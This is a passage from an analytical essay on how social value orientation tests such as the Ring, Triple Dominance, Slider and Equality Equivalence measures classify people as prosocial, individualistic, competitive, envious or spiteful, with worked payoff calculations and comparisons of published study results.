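In van Dijk and colleagues' first test, people could fall anywhere on the circle, but the mean angle was 3°, the middle 80% were between −20° and 20°, and 95% were between −45° and 45°. *Social Propensities* points out that a circle of motives, or circumplex, is more than a two-dimensional space, because it implies a particular pattern of correlations among the motives. Cooperation and competition are at right angles. If people were spread evenly around the circle, how far they leaned towards one would be uncorrelated with how far they leaned towards the other. But in a narrow arc around 0°, anyone who turns towards cooperation turns away from competition, so the correlation would be strongly negative. The people in this experiment were spread along such an arc, which is close to a line.

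Behaviour in other games also roughly follows the order of the angles. Liebrand (1984), in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*, had groups of seven draw on a shared resource. Competitive subjects took the most, individualistic subjects took the next most, and cooperative and altruistic subjects took the least. A continuum predicts this order, but so would a separate competitive type whose members happen to be greedier, so group averages cannot distinguish the two explanations.

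The angle can also change in response to how another person behaves. After the first test, most of the Amsterdam subjects played 25 rounds of a public goods game in pairs and then took the Ring Measure again, this time dividing money with their partner. Their angle fell by about 4° on average. It fell by 8° among 12 people who kept up their contributions in the last round while their partner did not, and rose by 7° among the five who kept them up and whose partner did too. These groups are very small, but in a regression on the larger sample, people who had earned more with their partner also had higher angles. Good and bad experiences seem to move people in opposite directions on the same scale, which fits Levine's idea that the weight depends on who the other person is.

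### Motives that have no fixed direction

Kenneth MacCrimmon and David Messick (1976) drew up a longer list of motives in *A framework for social motives*. They began with self-interest, self-sacrifice, altruism, aggression, cooperation and competition, which they defined using only sums and differences of payoffs. These six all have a place on the circle. They then added motives concerned with proportions, motives that depend on whether a person is ahead or behind, and several ways of combining motives.

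Someone who wants the highest ratio of their own payoff to the other person's, for example, has no fixed direction on the circle. For small changes, the weight they put on the other's payoff is minus the current ratio, so it is −2 at 100/50 and −0.5 at 50/100. A weight below −1 could therefore come from either wanting a proportionally bigger lead or having a taste for harm. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to offer the same trade at several starting ratios.

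One of the combinations is lexicographic, meaning that a second motive matters only when the first leaves a tie. A person might always take the most money and, when two options pay them equally, choose the one worse for the other person. This person never gives up money to harm someone, so they are not spiteful in the sense used here.

Motives that depend on being ahead or behind matter most for the single scale, because they could make the same person both generous and spiteful. The Ring Measure offers a way to detect them, but its usual scoring discards it. Every choice on the circle has a counterpart on the opposite side with the same trade-off. Choosing 483/−129 over 496/−65 costs the decider 13 cents and the other person 64. Choosing −496/65 over −483/129 costs them the same amounts, but now the decider is behind instead of ahead. A person who puts a single weight on the other's payoff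 must answer both in the same way. If the answers differ, being ahead or behind may be the reason, although the decider is also losing money in the second case, and people may treat losses differently.

### Van Lange's equality term

Paul Van Lange's integrative model of 1999 adds a wish for equality to the weights on the two payoffs. It describes people as valuing their own outcome, the other person's outcome and equality between the two, each with its own weight. If the weight on one's own outcome is 1 and the size of the gap measures inequality, the model becomes

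u = own payoff + b × other's payoff − e × gap,

where e is the strength of the wish for equality. With e = 0, this is the single-weight model. With e above zero, raising the other person's payoff widens the gap when the other person is already ahead and narrows it when they are behind. The weight that governs choices is then

(b + e)/(1 − e) when ahead, and (b − e)/(1 + e) when behind.

These formulas assume that e is below 1, so that people still value their own money when ahead.

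Someone with b = 0 and e = 0.5 has no direct feeling about the other person's payoff but dislikes gaps between their payoffs. When ahead, they act on a weight of 1 and will give up as much as a dollar to give the other person a dollar. When behind, they act on a weight of −1/3 and will pay up to 33 cents to destroy a dollar of the other person's. They would therefore do the harm in the second of the two choices above but not in the first. Economists' models of inequality aversion produce the same reversal.

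On the 32-choice Ring Measure, this person's total would be 837/225, with an angle of 15° and a length of 867. They would easily pass the consistency check and look like a mild altruist with a weight of 0.27, though they don't behave that way in either position. A person who cared only about equality would pick the equal points 354/354 and −354/−354 twice each and never pick the two most unequal points. Their choices would cancel out, leaving a total of length zero, so a researcher would discard this person as inconsistent even though they had followed one rule throughout.

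How common such people are depends partly on what prosocials want. *Instruments* cites Eek and Gärling (2006), who showed that prosocials mainly seek equal outcomes rather than the highest joint outcome. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008) accordingly revises the theory to give equality a larger role in the prosocial orientation. In *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism*, van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006) found experimentally that individualists also demand equal outcomes in interdependent situations. They suggest that norms of fairness may override a person's social value orientation. If so, the strength of e cannot be inferred from a person's category, and it may also vary with the situation.

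With the equality term included, a single number is no longer enough to describe a person, because two people with the same b can behave differently if their values of e differ. The term preserves a narrower version of the continuum claim, in which helping and harming are opposites within each position, ahead or behind. A wish for equality could explain the behavior of Sadrieh and Schröder's subjects who gave when ahead and destroyed when behind, but not of any who did both from the same position.

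Concern for equality also cannot explain spite towards someone who is already worse off. To choose 85/15 over 100/50, a person with e = 0.5 would need b to be below −0.71, compared with −0.43 for a person with no concern for equality. A negative e doesn't describe competitors either, because a person who likes gaps would like them even when behind, and would give up some of their own payoff to fall further behind. Competitors want a lead, which requires a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

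In choices between two people's payoffs, the equality term is also indistinguishable from placing one weight on the other person's payoff when ahead and another when behind. Any two weights above −1 correspond to some combination of b and e. For example, someone who will pay up to 20 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead, or to destroy a dollar of theirs when behind, has b = −0.04 and e = 0.2. One could describe this person as kind when ahead and spiteful when behind, or as a near-individualist who dislikes inequality, and both descriptions predict the same choices.

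## How the two standard tests separate competitors from individualists

Researchers now usually measure social value orientation with one of two short tests. In the Triple Dominance Measure, which Paul Van Lange and colleagues published in 1997, people choose among three options nine times and are sorted into a category. In the Slider Measure, which Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2011, they mark six scales and are scored with an angle. Both tests use a small, fixed set of payoffs, so we can calculate the result that any weight b will produce.

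### Nine choices among three options

A typical Triple Dominance item offers a prosocial option of 480/480, an individualistic option of 540/280 and a competitive option of 480/80, with the chooser's own payoff first. Anyone who makes at least six choices of one kind gets that label, and everyone else remains unclassified.

Moving from 540/280 to 480/80 costs the chooser 60 and the other person 200, so the price of harm is 0.30. Moving from 540/280 to 480/480 costs the chooser 60 and gives the other person 200, so the price of help is also 0.30. The items, as Liu and colleagues list them, give these prices:

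| Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Price of harm | Price of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480/480 | 540/280 | 480/80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 500/500 | 560/300 | 500/100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 520/520 | 580/320 | 520/120 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 490/490 | 560/300 | 500/100 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 500/500 | 560/300 | 490/90 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 500/500 | 570/300 | 500/100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 510/510 | 560/300 | 510/110 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
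| 500/500 | 550/300 | 500/100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 490/490 | 540/300 | 480/100 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Someone with b = −0.28 makes two competitive choices and counts as an individualist, while someone with b = −0.31 makes seven and counts as a competitor, so the cut-point is −0.30. Similarly, someone with b = 0.28 makes three prosocial choices and someone with b = 0.31 makes seven, so the positive cut-point is 0.30.

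All nine items test whether someone would pay about 30 cents to raise or lower the other person's payoff by a dollar, so people with weights of −0.36 and −5 give identical answers. Anyone with a fixed weight also receives a label, unless that weight is exactly 0.30 or −0.30, which produces ties. The 10% or more of people whom researchers typically cannot classify are therefore either not following a fixed weight or making mistakes.

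### Six sliders and one angle

Each scale in the Slider Measure runs between two divisions of payoffs in nine steps. The six scales connect four points on the plane of own and other's payoffs: 50/100, 85/85, 100/50 and 85/15. A person who gives the other's payoff a fixed weight b always chooses one end of a scale, depending on whether b is above or below a particular value.

| Slider | End chosen with a lower b | End chosen with a higher b | Switch at b = |
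|---|---|---|---|
| Costly harm | 85/15 | 100/50 | −0.43 |
| Free harm | 85/15 | 85/85 | 0 |
| Selfish or altruistic | 85/15 | 50/100 | 0.41 |
| Selfish or equal | 100/50 | 85/85 | 0.43 |
| Constant sum | 100/50 | 50/100 | 1 |
| Equal or altruistic | 85/85 | 50/100 | 2.33 |

The names are only for convenience. To score the test, the researcher averages the six payoffs to self and the six payoffs to the other person, subtracts 50 from each average, and computes

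SVO angle = arctan[(average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50)].

The 50 is there because the payoffs lie on or near a circle centred on 50/50. Murphy and colleagues count people above 57.15° as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocials, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitors. Each cut-off is the midpoint between the scores that perfect examples of two neighbouring types would get. A perfect competitor scores −16.26°. A perfect individualist scores anywhere from −7.82° to 7.82°, because someone who ignores the other person's payoff has no preference on the free-harm slider. The cut-off between competitors and individualists is therefore −12.04°, halfway between −16.26° and −7.82°.

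Someone with b = −0.3 chooses 85/15 on the free-harm slider but 100/50 on the costly-harm slider, because they wouldn't give up 15 to take 35 from the other person. Over all six sliders they average 92.5 for themselves and 44.2 for the other person. Their angle is arctan(−5.8/42.5), or −7.82°, so they count as an individualist. If b were −0.5, they would change only their answer on the costly-harm slider. The averages would then be 90 and 38.3, the angle would be −16.26°, and they would count as a competitor.

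Repeating the calculation for every range of b gives seven possible scores.

| Weight b | True direction | SVO angle | Category | Tangent of SVO angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | Below −23° | −16.26° | Competitor | −0.29 |
| −0.43 to 0 | −23° to 0° | −7.82° | Individualist | −0.14 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 0° to 22° | 7.82° | Individualist | 0.14 |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 22° to 23° | 28.6° | Prosocial | 0.55 |
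| 0.43 to 1 | 23° to 45° | 37.09° | Prosocial | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 45° to 67° | 52.91° | Prosocial | 1.32 |
| Above 2.33 | Above 67° | 61.39° | Altruist | 1.83 |

The scale has four cut-points above zero and only one below, so it distinguishes five degrees of kindness but only two of spite. The milder degree of spite falls in the individualist category. A person who would pay 40 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar therefore gets the same label as someone who would never pay to harm anyone. Their exact scores differ, since the mildly spiteful person scores −7.82°, but a researcher who keeps only the categories loses this difference.

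Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their items cover only part of the circle, which squeezes the scores towards the upper right, but they say this does not harm the measure's validity. That is reasonable if the aim is to rank people by generosity, but too optimistic if the aim is to study spite. The full Slider Measure also has nine optional sliders, which separate a wish for equality from a wish for a high joint payoff. On all nine, lowering the other person's payoff raises one's own. People can therefore give up some of their own payoff to lower the other person's on only one of the fifteen sliders.

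### Reading a weight off the angle

The last column of the table matters because some economists use the angle to estimate b, the weight on the other person's payoff. *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure* (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019) provides software that runs the test and reports the tangent of the SVO angle as this weight. The tangent would be the right formula if the angle were the person's true direction. But a pure competitor, whose weight is −1, gets an estimate of −0.29, the lowest the test can give, and so does someone with a weight of −3. A person whose weight really was −0.29 would score −7.82° and get an estimate of −0.14, so −0.29 is outside the range of weights that produce the competitor's score. It is safer to use the six answers as bounds on b. Choosing 85/15 on the costly-harm slider shows that b is below −0.43,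 and nothing else on the test narrows it further.

Peaks in the distribution of scores are weak evidence that people fall into distinct types. Murphy and colleagues found several peaks, with 7.82° the most common score. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, found two peaks in a large American sample, near 10° and near 35°. A population whose weights varied smoothly would also bunch up at 7.82° and 37.09°, because each of those two scores covers a wide range of weights.

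Scores between the peaks come from people who stop partway along a slider. Someone with a fixed weight has no reason to do this unless they are exactly indifferent. Some of these people may be imprecise, and others may want equal payoffs. Someone who always made the gap between payoffs as small as possible would score 37.48°, less than half a degree from the score of someone with a weight between 0.43 and 1 and no interest in equality. Many small differences in the angle therefore reflect something other than the size of b.

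### What neither test can detect

On both tests, anyone who gives up some of their own payoff to harm the other person still ends up with more than that person. In the Triple Dominance Measure, the competitive options leave the chooser with 480 to 520 and the other person with 80 to 120. On the Slider Measure item where harming the other person lowers the chooser's own payoff, the chooser has more at every step from 100/50 to 85/15. The Slider Measure also includes divisions where the other person has more, such as 50/100, but moving away from them increases the chooser's own payoff, so a selfish person would move away from them too.

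Neither test can therefore detect someone who pays to harm a richer person. Suppose a man ignores the other person's payoff when he is ahead but would pay 50 cents to take a dollar from anyone who has more than he does. He would answer both tests exactly as a perfect individualist would.

The tests also cannot distinguish a wish to be ahead from a taste for harm. That would require a choice in which a person gives up at least 1 unit of their own payoff for each unit the other loses, and the most that either test includes is 0.43. Someone who values their lead with strength k places a weight of −k/(1 + k) on the other's payoff, so they count as a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure if k exceeds 0.43 and on the Slider Measure if k exceeds 0.75. On both tests, a competitor is therefore anyone who places enough negative weight on the other's payoff, whatever the reason.

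### The same people on both tests

The Triple Dominance Measure should label more people as competitors than the Slider Measure, because its cut-point is −0.30 rather than −0.43. Liu and colleagues gave both tests to 8,021 participants, mostly students. Of the whole sample, the Triple Dominance Measure labelled 11.4% as competitors (13.7% of those it could classify), and the Slider Measure labelled 2.7%. Among the 6,672 people with a label on both tests, the labels matched for 69.6%.

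| | Prosocial on Triple Dominance | Individualist on Triple Dominance | Competitor on Triple Dominance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial on Slider | 2,934 | 606 | 215 | 3,755 |
| Individualist on Slider | 647 | 1,546 | 532 | 2,725 |
| Competitor on Slider | 13 | 13 | 166 | 192 |
| Total | 3,594 | 2,165 | 913 | 6,672 |

Of the 913 people classified as competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure, only 166 were also classified as competitors on the Slider Measure. The other 747 make up about 37% of all disagreements between the two measures. Most of the remaining disagreements are people classified as prosocial on one measure and individualist on the other, in roughly equal numbers each way.

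Agreement between the two tests ranged from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland, and was generally higher in countries with fewer competitors. On the Triple Dominance Measure, competitors made up 3.3% of the Swedish sample and 3.8% of the Belgian one, but 22.5% of the Argentine and 31.0% of the South African. Some national samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Missing options and different prices

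Liu and colleagues attribute the shortage of competitors on the Slider Measure mainly to a lack of options that distinguish them from individualists. Competitors and individualists prefer the same end of four of the six sliders, so only the two harm sliders can separate them, while all nine Triple Dominance items can. To test this explanation, they computed an angle for each slider separately and averaged it within each Triple Dominance group.

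| Slider | Possible angles | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free harm | −45° to 45° | 41.7° | 29.8° | −0.9° |
| Costly harm | −45° to 0° | −1.9° | −2.2° | −13.0° |
| Selfish or altruistic | −45° to 90° | 30.7° | −14.4° | −18.4° |
| Selfish or equal | 0° to 45° | 34.3° | 13.7° | 11.6° |
| Constant sum | 0° to 90° | 33.3° | 13.8° | 13.2° |
| Equal or altruistic | 45° to 90° | 50.3° | 49.0° | 48.1° |

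As predicted, competitors differed clearly from individualists only on the two harm sliders. The difference was large on the free-harm slider (1.36 standard deviations) and moderate on the costly-harm slider (0.47). On the slider from 85/15 to 50/100, the difference was small, and on the other three it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even with the missing options, the test still identifies a consistent competitor. Murphy and colleagues allowed for the four uninformative sliders when they set the cut-off at −12.04°, and a competitor who answers all six consistently scores −16.26°. But the missing options leave very little room for error. Since −16.26° is the lowest possible score, every slip moves a competitor towards the individualists. Someone who answers five sliders as a perfect competitor, but stops at 76/36 instead of 85/15 on the slider from 85/15 to 50/100, scores −11.98°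 and is classified as an individualist. On the Triple Dominance Measure, a competitor can get three of the nine items wrong and still be classified as a competitor.

The two tests also require different sacrifices to change the other person's payoff, which could explain some disagreements even if nobody made an error. A person with a weight between −0.43 and −0.30 is a competitor on the Triple Dominance Measure and an individualist on the Slider Measure. Similarly, a person with a weight between 0.30 and 0.41 is a prosocial on the first and an individualist on the second. This difference could account for the 532 competitors and 647 prosocials who became individualists on the Slider Measure, which is 58% of the disagreements. It cannot account for the 606 people who moved from individualist to prosocial, or the 215 who moved from competitor to prosocial.

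Results on the costly-harm slider fit the price explanation fairly well. Competitors averaged −13.0°, as they would if 29% had chosen 85/15 and the rest 100/50. Many people who would pay 30 cents to take a dollar from someone may well refuse to pay 43.

The results from the free-harm slider do not fit. Anyone with a negative weight should choose 85/15, which costs them nothing, and score −45°. The competitors' average was −0.9°, as if half had chosen 85/15 and half 85/85. Missing options cannot explain this either, because the slider offered the competitive option at no cost. These people had already made nearly the same choice on the other test. On six of the nine Triple Dominance items, the prosocial and competitive options pay the chooser the same amount, as with 480/480 and 480/80. A competitor who makes at least six competitive choices has therefore chosen the harmful option at least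 three times when an equal split would have paid them the same.

For many people labeled competitors by the Triple Dominance Measure, no fixed weight fits both sets of answers. Liu and colleagues notice this reversal and suggest that the format of the tests may be responsible. Presenting three separate options might draw attention to the competitive one and make it more tempting, so that the Triple Dominance Measure labels too many people competitors. Or a continuous scale might discourage people from expressing a real competitive preference. Liu and colleagues think the second explanation is more important, because competitors also differ from other people in how much they trust and consider strangers. This difference suggests that the group contains some real competitors, but a group can differ on average even if many of its members are mislabeled.

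They also report that competitive options change the behaviour of people who aren't competitors. Prosocials scored higher on the free-harm slider than on the slider from 100/50 to 85/85, and individualists scored lower on the slider from 85/15 to 50/100 than on the one from 100/50 to 50/100. But neither comparison holds the trade-off constant. Being generous lowers the chooser's own payoff by 15 on the slider from 100/50 to 85/85 and by nothing on the free-harm slider, so that difference alone would predict more generosity on the free-harm slider. The selfish end of a slider scores −45° if it is 85/15 but 0° if it is 100/50, so individualists who make the same selfish choice on both will appear to have changed. To test whether a competitive option changes behaviour, an experimenter would have to add one to an otherwise identical choice.

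In Murphy and colleagues' own study, however, which paid people according to their choices, competitors made up 2 to 3% of the sample on both the Triple Dominance Measure and the Slider Measure. On the Ring Measure, which offers many more chances to compete, the share was 2 to 4%. The study had about 50 people, so these shares amount to one or two people each, and a moderate difference between the tests could easily have gone unnoticed. The subjects were also at a European university, and the two tests were fairly close in Liu and colleagues' Swiss sample too, at 4.9% and 2.7%.

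The 13.7% figure seems too high for the share of people who are consistently willing to pay to harm others, and the 2.7% figure seems to miss some who would pay if the harm cost them less. It would be most useful to know how many people choose 85/15 on the free-harm slider and 100/50 on the costly-harm slider, because their weights should lie between −0.43 and 0, but neither set of categories shows this.

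### Careless answers

Random answers have very different effects on the two tests. Random choices on the six sliders average about 80 for oneself and 62.5 for the other person, which gives an angle of 22.6°. This is almost exactly the cut-off between individualists and prosocials, so people who answer carelessly will mostly fall into one of those two groups and hardly ever look competitive. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) examined how the test handles random responses and found that the great majority came out as cooperative or individualistic, and few as altruistic or competitive.

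A person who answers the Triple Dominance Measure at random has a 4.2% chance of making six or more competitive choices, the same chance as for each of the other two categories, and an 87% chance of remaining unclassified. Random answers could therefore inflate a small category, but probably not by much in Liu and colleagues' data. Even if all 1,349 people they could not classify had answered at random, only about 66 of the 913 competitors would be expected to have been classified that way by chance. Random answers thus explain few of the extra competitors. People who consistently misread the test, for instance by confusing the two payoffs, could explain more.

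About 10% of Liu and colleagues' sample failed the Slider Measure's transitivity check, meaning their choices did not imply a consistent ranking of the four types of outcome. Liu and colleagues kept these people in the main analysis but found a similar pattern without them. In Murphy and colleagues' study, only 2% failed the check.

### Whether people get the same result twice

Murphy and colleagues gave 46 people the Slider Measure twice, a week apart. People's angles from the two sessions correlated at 0.915, and 89% of people stayed in the same category. For the Triple Dominance Measure, 70% did. Liu and colleagues use these figures to argue that the two tests could not be expected to agree more than about 80% of the time, which makes the 69.6% agreement they found look better.

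That ceiling is probably too low. Most of the changes on the Triple Dominance Measure involved people who were unclassified on one occasion. Of the 35 people who received a label both times, 31 received the same one, which is also 89%. This is the fairer comparison because Liu and colleagues' agreement figure leaves out unclassified people, and it suggests that the tests disagree more than their own unreliability would explain. The same data include too few competitors to show much about how stable that label is. On the Triple Dominance Measure, one person was a competitor in the first session and a different person was in the second. On the Slider Measure, two people were competitors in the first session, and one of them still was in the second.

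Liu and colleagues measured a different kind of reliability, how consistently people answer the items within one test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Triple Dominance Measure scored 0.96 and the Slider Measure 0.71. The Slider Measure's score fell to 0.47 when they coded answers only as competitive or not and used only the three sliders with a competitive end. These figures overstate the Triple Dominance Measure's advantage. Its items are near copies of one another, which almost guarantees a high score. The three sliders differ in whether harming the other person lowers, leaves unchanged or raises one's own payoff. A person with b = −0.2 should therefore answer them differently, which would count as inconsistency.

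Frei and colleagues followed people for much longer. They recruited 1,009 Americans through an online labour market in 2015 and tested them up to six times over four years, paying them small amounts of real money. People's ranks on the Slider Measure were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Single decisions were less stable, and their two-year correlations were 0.45 for giving in a dictator game and 0.33 for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Scores on personality questionnaires tend to be more stable. Frei and colleagues cite a four-year correlation of 0.68 for agreeableness.

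The costly-harm slider was much less stable than the test as a whole. People's earlier and later responses to it correlated at 0.26 after two years and 0.31 after four, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 for the slider from 85/15 to 50/100. Frei and colleagues conclude that people's tendency to consider others or not is stable, but the form it takes, such as competing rather than merely being selfish, depends more on the situation.

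The correlation could also be low because almost everyone chooses 100/50 or close to it on this slider, so small slips among the majority determine much of the ranking. This could happen even if a few spiteful people chose 85/15 every time. The stakes were also tiny. At 50 cents per 100 points, choosing 85/15 over 100/50 cost 7.5 cents, and only if that decision was selected for payment. A better test of stability would follow the people who chose 85/15 and count how many did so again.

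### Levine's weights on the two tests

The weights Levine estimated from bargaining can be checked against the cut-points on the allocation tests. Levine's spiteful type (20% of people) gives a stranger of average character a weight of −0.69, the normal type (52%) a weight of −0.22, and the altruistic type (28%) a weight of 0.13. On both tests, only the spiteful type passes the cut-point for a competitor, and no type passes the one for a prosocial.

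| Category | Predicted from Levine's weights | Triple Dominance | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 0% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Individualist | 80% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Competitor | 20% | 13.7% | 2.7% |

The observed figures are from Liu and colleagues. The predicted share of competitors is fairly close to the Triple Dominance result, and nearly a fifth of the American sample were competitors. But the weights fail completely for prosocials, who are the majority on both tests.

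The free-harm slider shows the failure even more directly, because it depends only on whether a weight is positive or negative. By Levine's estimates, 72% of people should choose 85/15 over 85/85, and the average angle should be about −20°. Liu and colleagues' three groups, weighted by size, averaged about 32°. Even the individualists averaged 29.8°, although Levine's model predicts that most of them should be mildly spiteful.

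Adjusting the model doesn't make it fit the results of the two tests. If everyone assumed that the stranger was an altruist, the altruistic type's weight would rise to 0.29 and the normal type's to −0.06, but there would still be no prosocials, and 72% would still choose 85/15 when it was free. The ultimatum data alone would allow an altruistic coefficient as high as 0.90, which would make the altruists prosocial on both tests. But altruists are only 28% of people, about half the observed share of prosocials, and the model would no longer fit the centipede game.

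Levine's ultimatum responders had practised for nine rounds and were reacting to a demand, whereas people taking the allocation tests divide payoffs once with a stranger who has done nothing to them. Levine's data also cover 130 demands, while the allocation tests cover thousands of students. Liu and colleagues' participants made their Triple Dominance choices for a hypothetical other person, so generosity cost them no money. That probably isn't the main reason the results differ, since Murphy and colleagues and Frei and colleagues both paid their subjects and still found prosocial averages or majorities. The reaction to a demand probably matters more, since much of what Levine measured may be punishment of greedy proposers.

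A wish for equality could also reconcile some of the results. Consider a woman who gives no direct weight to the other person's payoff, but who is bothered by each dollar of difference between them as much as by losing 80 cents. If a proposer demands $7 of $10, she rejects the offer, because the $4 gap would bother her as much as losing $3.20, and she would receive only $3. In Levine's model this makes her look spiteful. Yet she counts as a prosocial on both the Triple Dominance Measure, where she picks the equal split every time, and the Slider Measure, where she scores about 35°. However, she would accept a demand of $6, which 18% of the responders in Levine's data rejected. A dislike of gaps could explain their refusal only if each dollar of difference bothered them more than losing two dollars, and people like that would throw away their own money to close a gap even when they were ahead.

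## Different weights when ahead and when behind

Someone who wants a bigger lead behaves as if they put a single negative weight, −k/(1 + k), on the other person's payoff, but only if the strength of that desire, k, is the same whether they are ahead or behind. If a woman wants to catch up with anyone who has more than she does (k = 1) but has no wish to pull away from anyone who has less (k = 0), her weight is −0.5 when she is behind and 0 when she is ahead, so no single value of b describes her.

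The difference shows up in two choices that both let her give up 10 to take 50 from the other person.

| Position | Options | Value to her | Value with a fixed weight of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 60/100 or 50/50 | 20 or 50 | 10 or 25 |
| Ahead | 100/60 or 90/10 | 100 or 90 | 70 or 85 |

She pays to harm the other person when she is behind, because she then values an option at her own payoff minus the gap between their payoffs. When she is ahead, she ignores the gap and keeps her money. Someone who puts a fixed weight of −0.5 on the other person's payoff pays in both cases.

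They would also stop at different points. Suppose each has 60, the other player has 100, and each can keep giving up 10 to destroy 50 of the other player's. The person whose weight changes when she is no longer behind stops at 50/50, because she has caught up. The person with the fixed weight goes on to 40/0.

Both show spite in the first choice, but her spite depends on being behind. In this section, envy means putting a negative weight on the other person's payoff only when behind, and unconditional spite means doing so whether ahead or behind.

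### Envy, guilt and the two weights

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known model of this kind in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). For two people it is

u = own − α × (other − own) when behind,

u = own − β × (own − other) when ahead.

Economists often call α envy and β guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that neither is negative and that envy is at least as strong as guilt. The woman above has α = 1 and β = 0. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) wrote the model as a weighted average of the two payoffs, and added a term for how the other person has behaved. Without that term, it is

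u = (1 − σ) × own + σ × other when behind,

u = (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other when ahead.

Setting σ = −α and ρ = β turns one model into the other. Dividing by the weight on one's own payoff gives the weights used here:

b when behind = σ/(1 − σ) = −α/(1 + α),

b when ahead = ρ/(1 − ρ) = β/(1 − β).

The models differ in which signs they allow for the weights. Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions exclude anyone who is kind when behind or hostile when ahead, which rules out both full altruism and unconditional spite. Charness and Rabin allow both but still keep b above −1, so neither model covers someone who would give up a dollar to destroy a dollar.

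Diaz, Houser and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction*, found support for Fehr and Schmidt's model by keeping each person's own payment constant, varying someone else's, and asking how satisfied the person was. Ratings like these can show that people dislike a gap, but not that they would pay to close it.

The signs of the two weights give nine possible types. The names are Kerschbamer's.

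| | Negative when behind | Zero when behind | Positive when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive when ahead** | Inequality-averse | Maximin | Altruistic |
| **Zero when ahead** | Envious | Selfish | Kiss-up |
| **Negative when ahead** | Spiteful | Kick-down | Equality-averse |

Maximin people want to raise the lower of the two payoffs, so they help when ahead and are neutral when behind. People who have the same weight when ahead and when behind can only be spiteful, selfish or altruistic, the three types on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Spite and altruism are still opposites in this table, but a second diagonal runs from inequality aversion to equality aversion.

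### The Equality Equivalence Test

Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test estimates the two weights separately. Every decision is between the same equal split and an unequal alternative. The alternative leaves the decider behind in the first list of decisions and ahead in the second. In the version Kerschbamer ran in Innsbruck, the equal split gave each person 10 euros.

| Row | Alternative in the behind list | Chosen if b when behind is at least | Alternative in the ahead list | Chosen if b when ahead is at most |
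|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8/13 | 0.67 | 8/7 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 9/13 | 0.33 | 9/7 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 10/13 | 0 | 10/7 | 0 |
| 4 | 11/13 | −0.33 | 11/7 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 12/13 | −0.67 | 12/7 | 0.67 |

Within each list, the alternative always gives the other person the same payoff, while the decider's payoff from it rises by one euro per row. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore switch from the equal split to the alternative at most once. The x-score, for the behind list, is 3.5 minus the row of the first switch, and the y-score, for the ahead list, is the row of the first switch minus 3.5. Someone who never switches counts as switching in row 6. Both scores run from −2.5 to 2.5, and positive scores mean goodwill.

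The woman with weights of −0.5 and 0 turns down 11/13, which is worth 9 to her, but accepts 12/13, which is worth 11. She switches in row 5, so her x-score is −1.5. On the ahead list she turns down 8/7 and 9/7, is indifferent between 10/10 and 10/7, and accepts 11/7. Her y-score is −0.5 or 0.5, depending on how she breaks the tie. Since scores of ±0.5 are consistent with neutrality, her choices fit envy. Someone with a fixed weight of −0.5 has the same x-score but accepts 9/7 over 10/10, so their y-score is also −1.5, which makes them spiteful.

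Because the types depend only on the sign of the weight, its size can vary within each position, but its sign can change only at equality. A person who thinks it fair to have 20% more than others but unfair to have 30% more would not fit. Kerschbamer also assumes that people prefer a larger equal split to a smaller one. A pure competitor, with a weight of −1, breaks this assumption by being indifferent between all equal splits, but the test would still classify them as spiteful.

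The Innsbruck experiment had 96 deciders, each paired with a passive recipient. To protect anonymity, Kerschbamer had deciders mark their choices on paper and identify themselves only by a number they had drawn, and an administrator who knew nothing about the experiment paid them the next day. Four deciders switched back and forth in their choices and were excluded. Among the remaining 92 deciders, 95% were at least as kind when ahead as when behind.

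The under-7% figure for spite in this experiment counts everyone with two negative scores. It includes people with scores of −0.5, who lower the other person's payoff when that is free but might never pay to do so. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018), Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk reclassified the same data and counted only one person (1%) as spiteful.

### Spite and envy in large samples

Researchers have since run the test on two much larger and more varied samples. In *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) gave 885 Danes fourteen choices between 50 kroner each and an unequal alternative, and classified the 650 who answered consistently. In *Social preferences and political attitudes*, Kerschbamer and Müller (2020) gave six lists to 2,794 members of a German survey panel.

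| Type | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 23.2% | 64.8% |
| Altruistic | 32.2% | 3.8% |
| Maximin | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| Selfish | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Envious | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Spiteful | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| Equality-averse | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Kiss-up | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Kick-down | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Far more people were willing to harm someone richer than someone poorer. Adding up the types, 31% of people in Denmark had a negative weight when behind and 4% when ahead. In Germany, the shares were 77% and 13%. Of the people who would pay to harm someone richer, only about one in ten would also pay to harm someone poorer.

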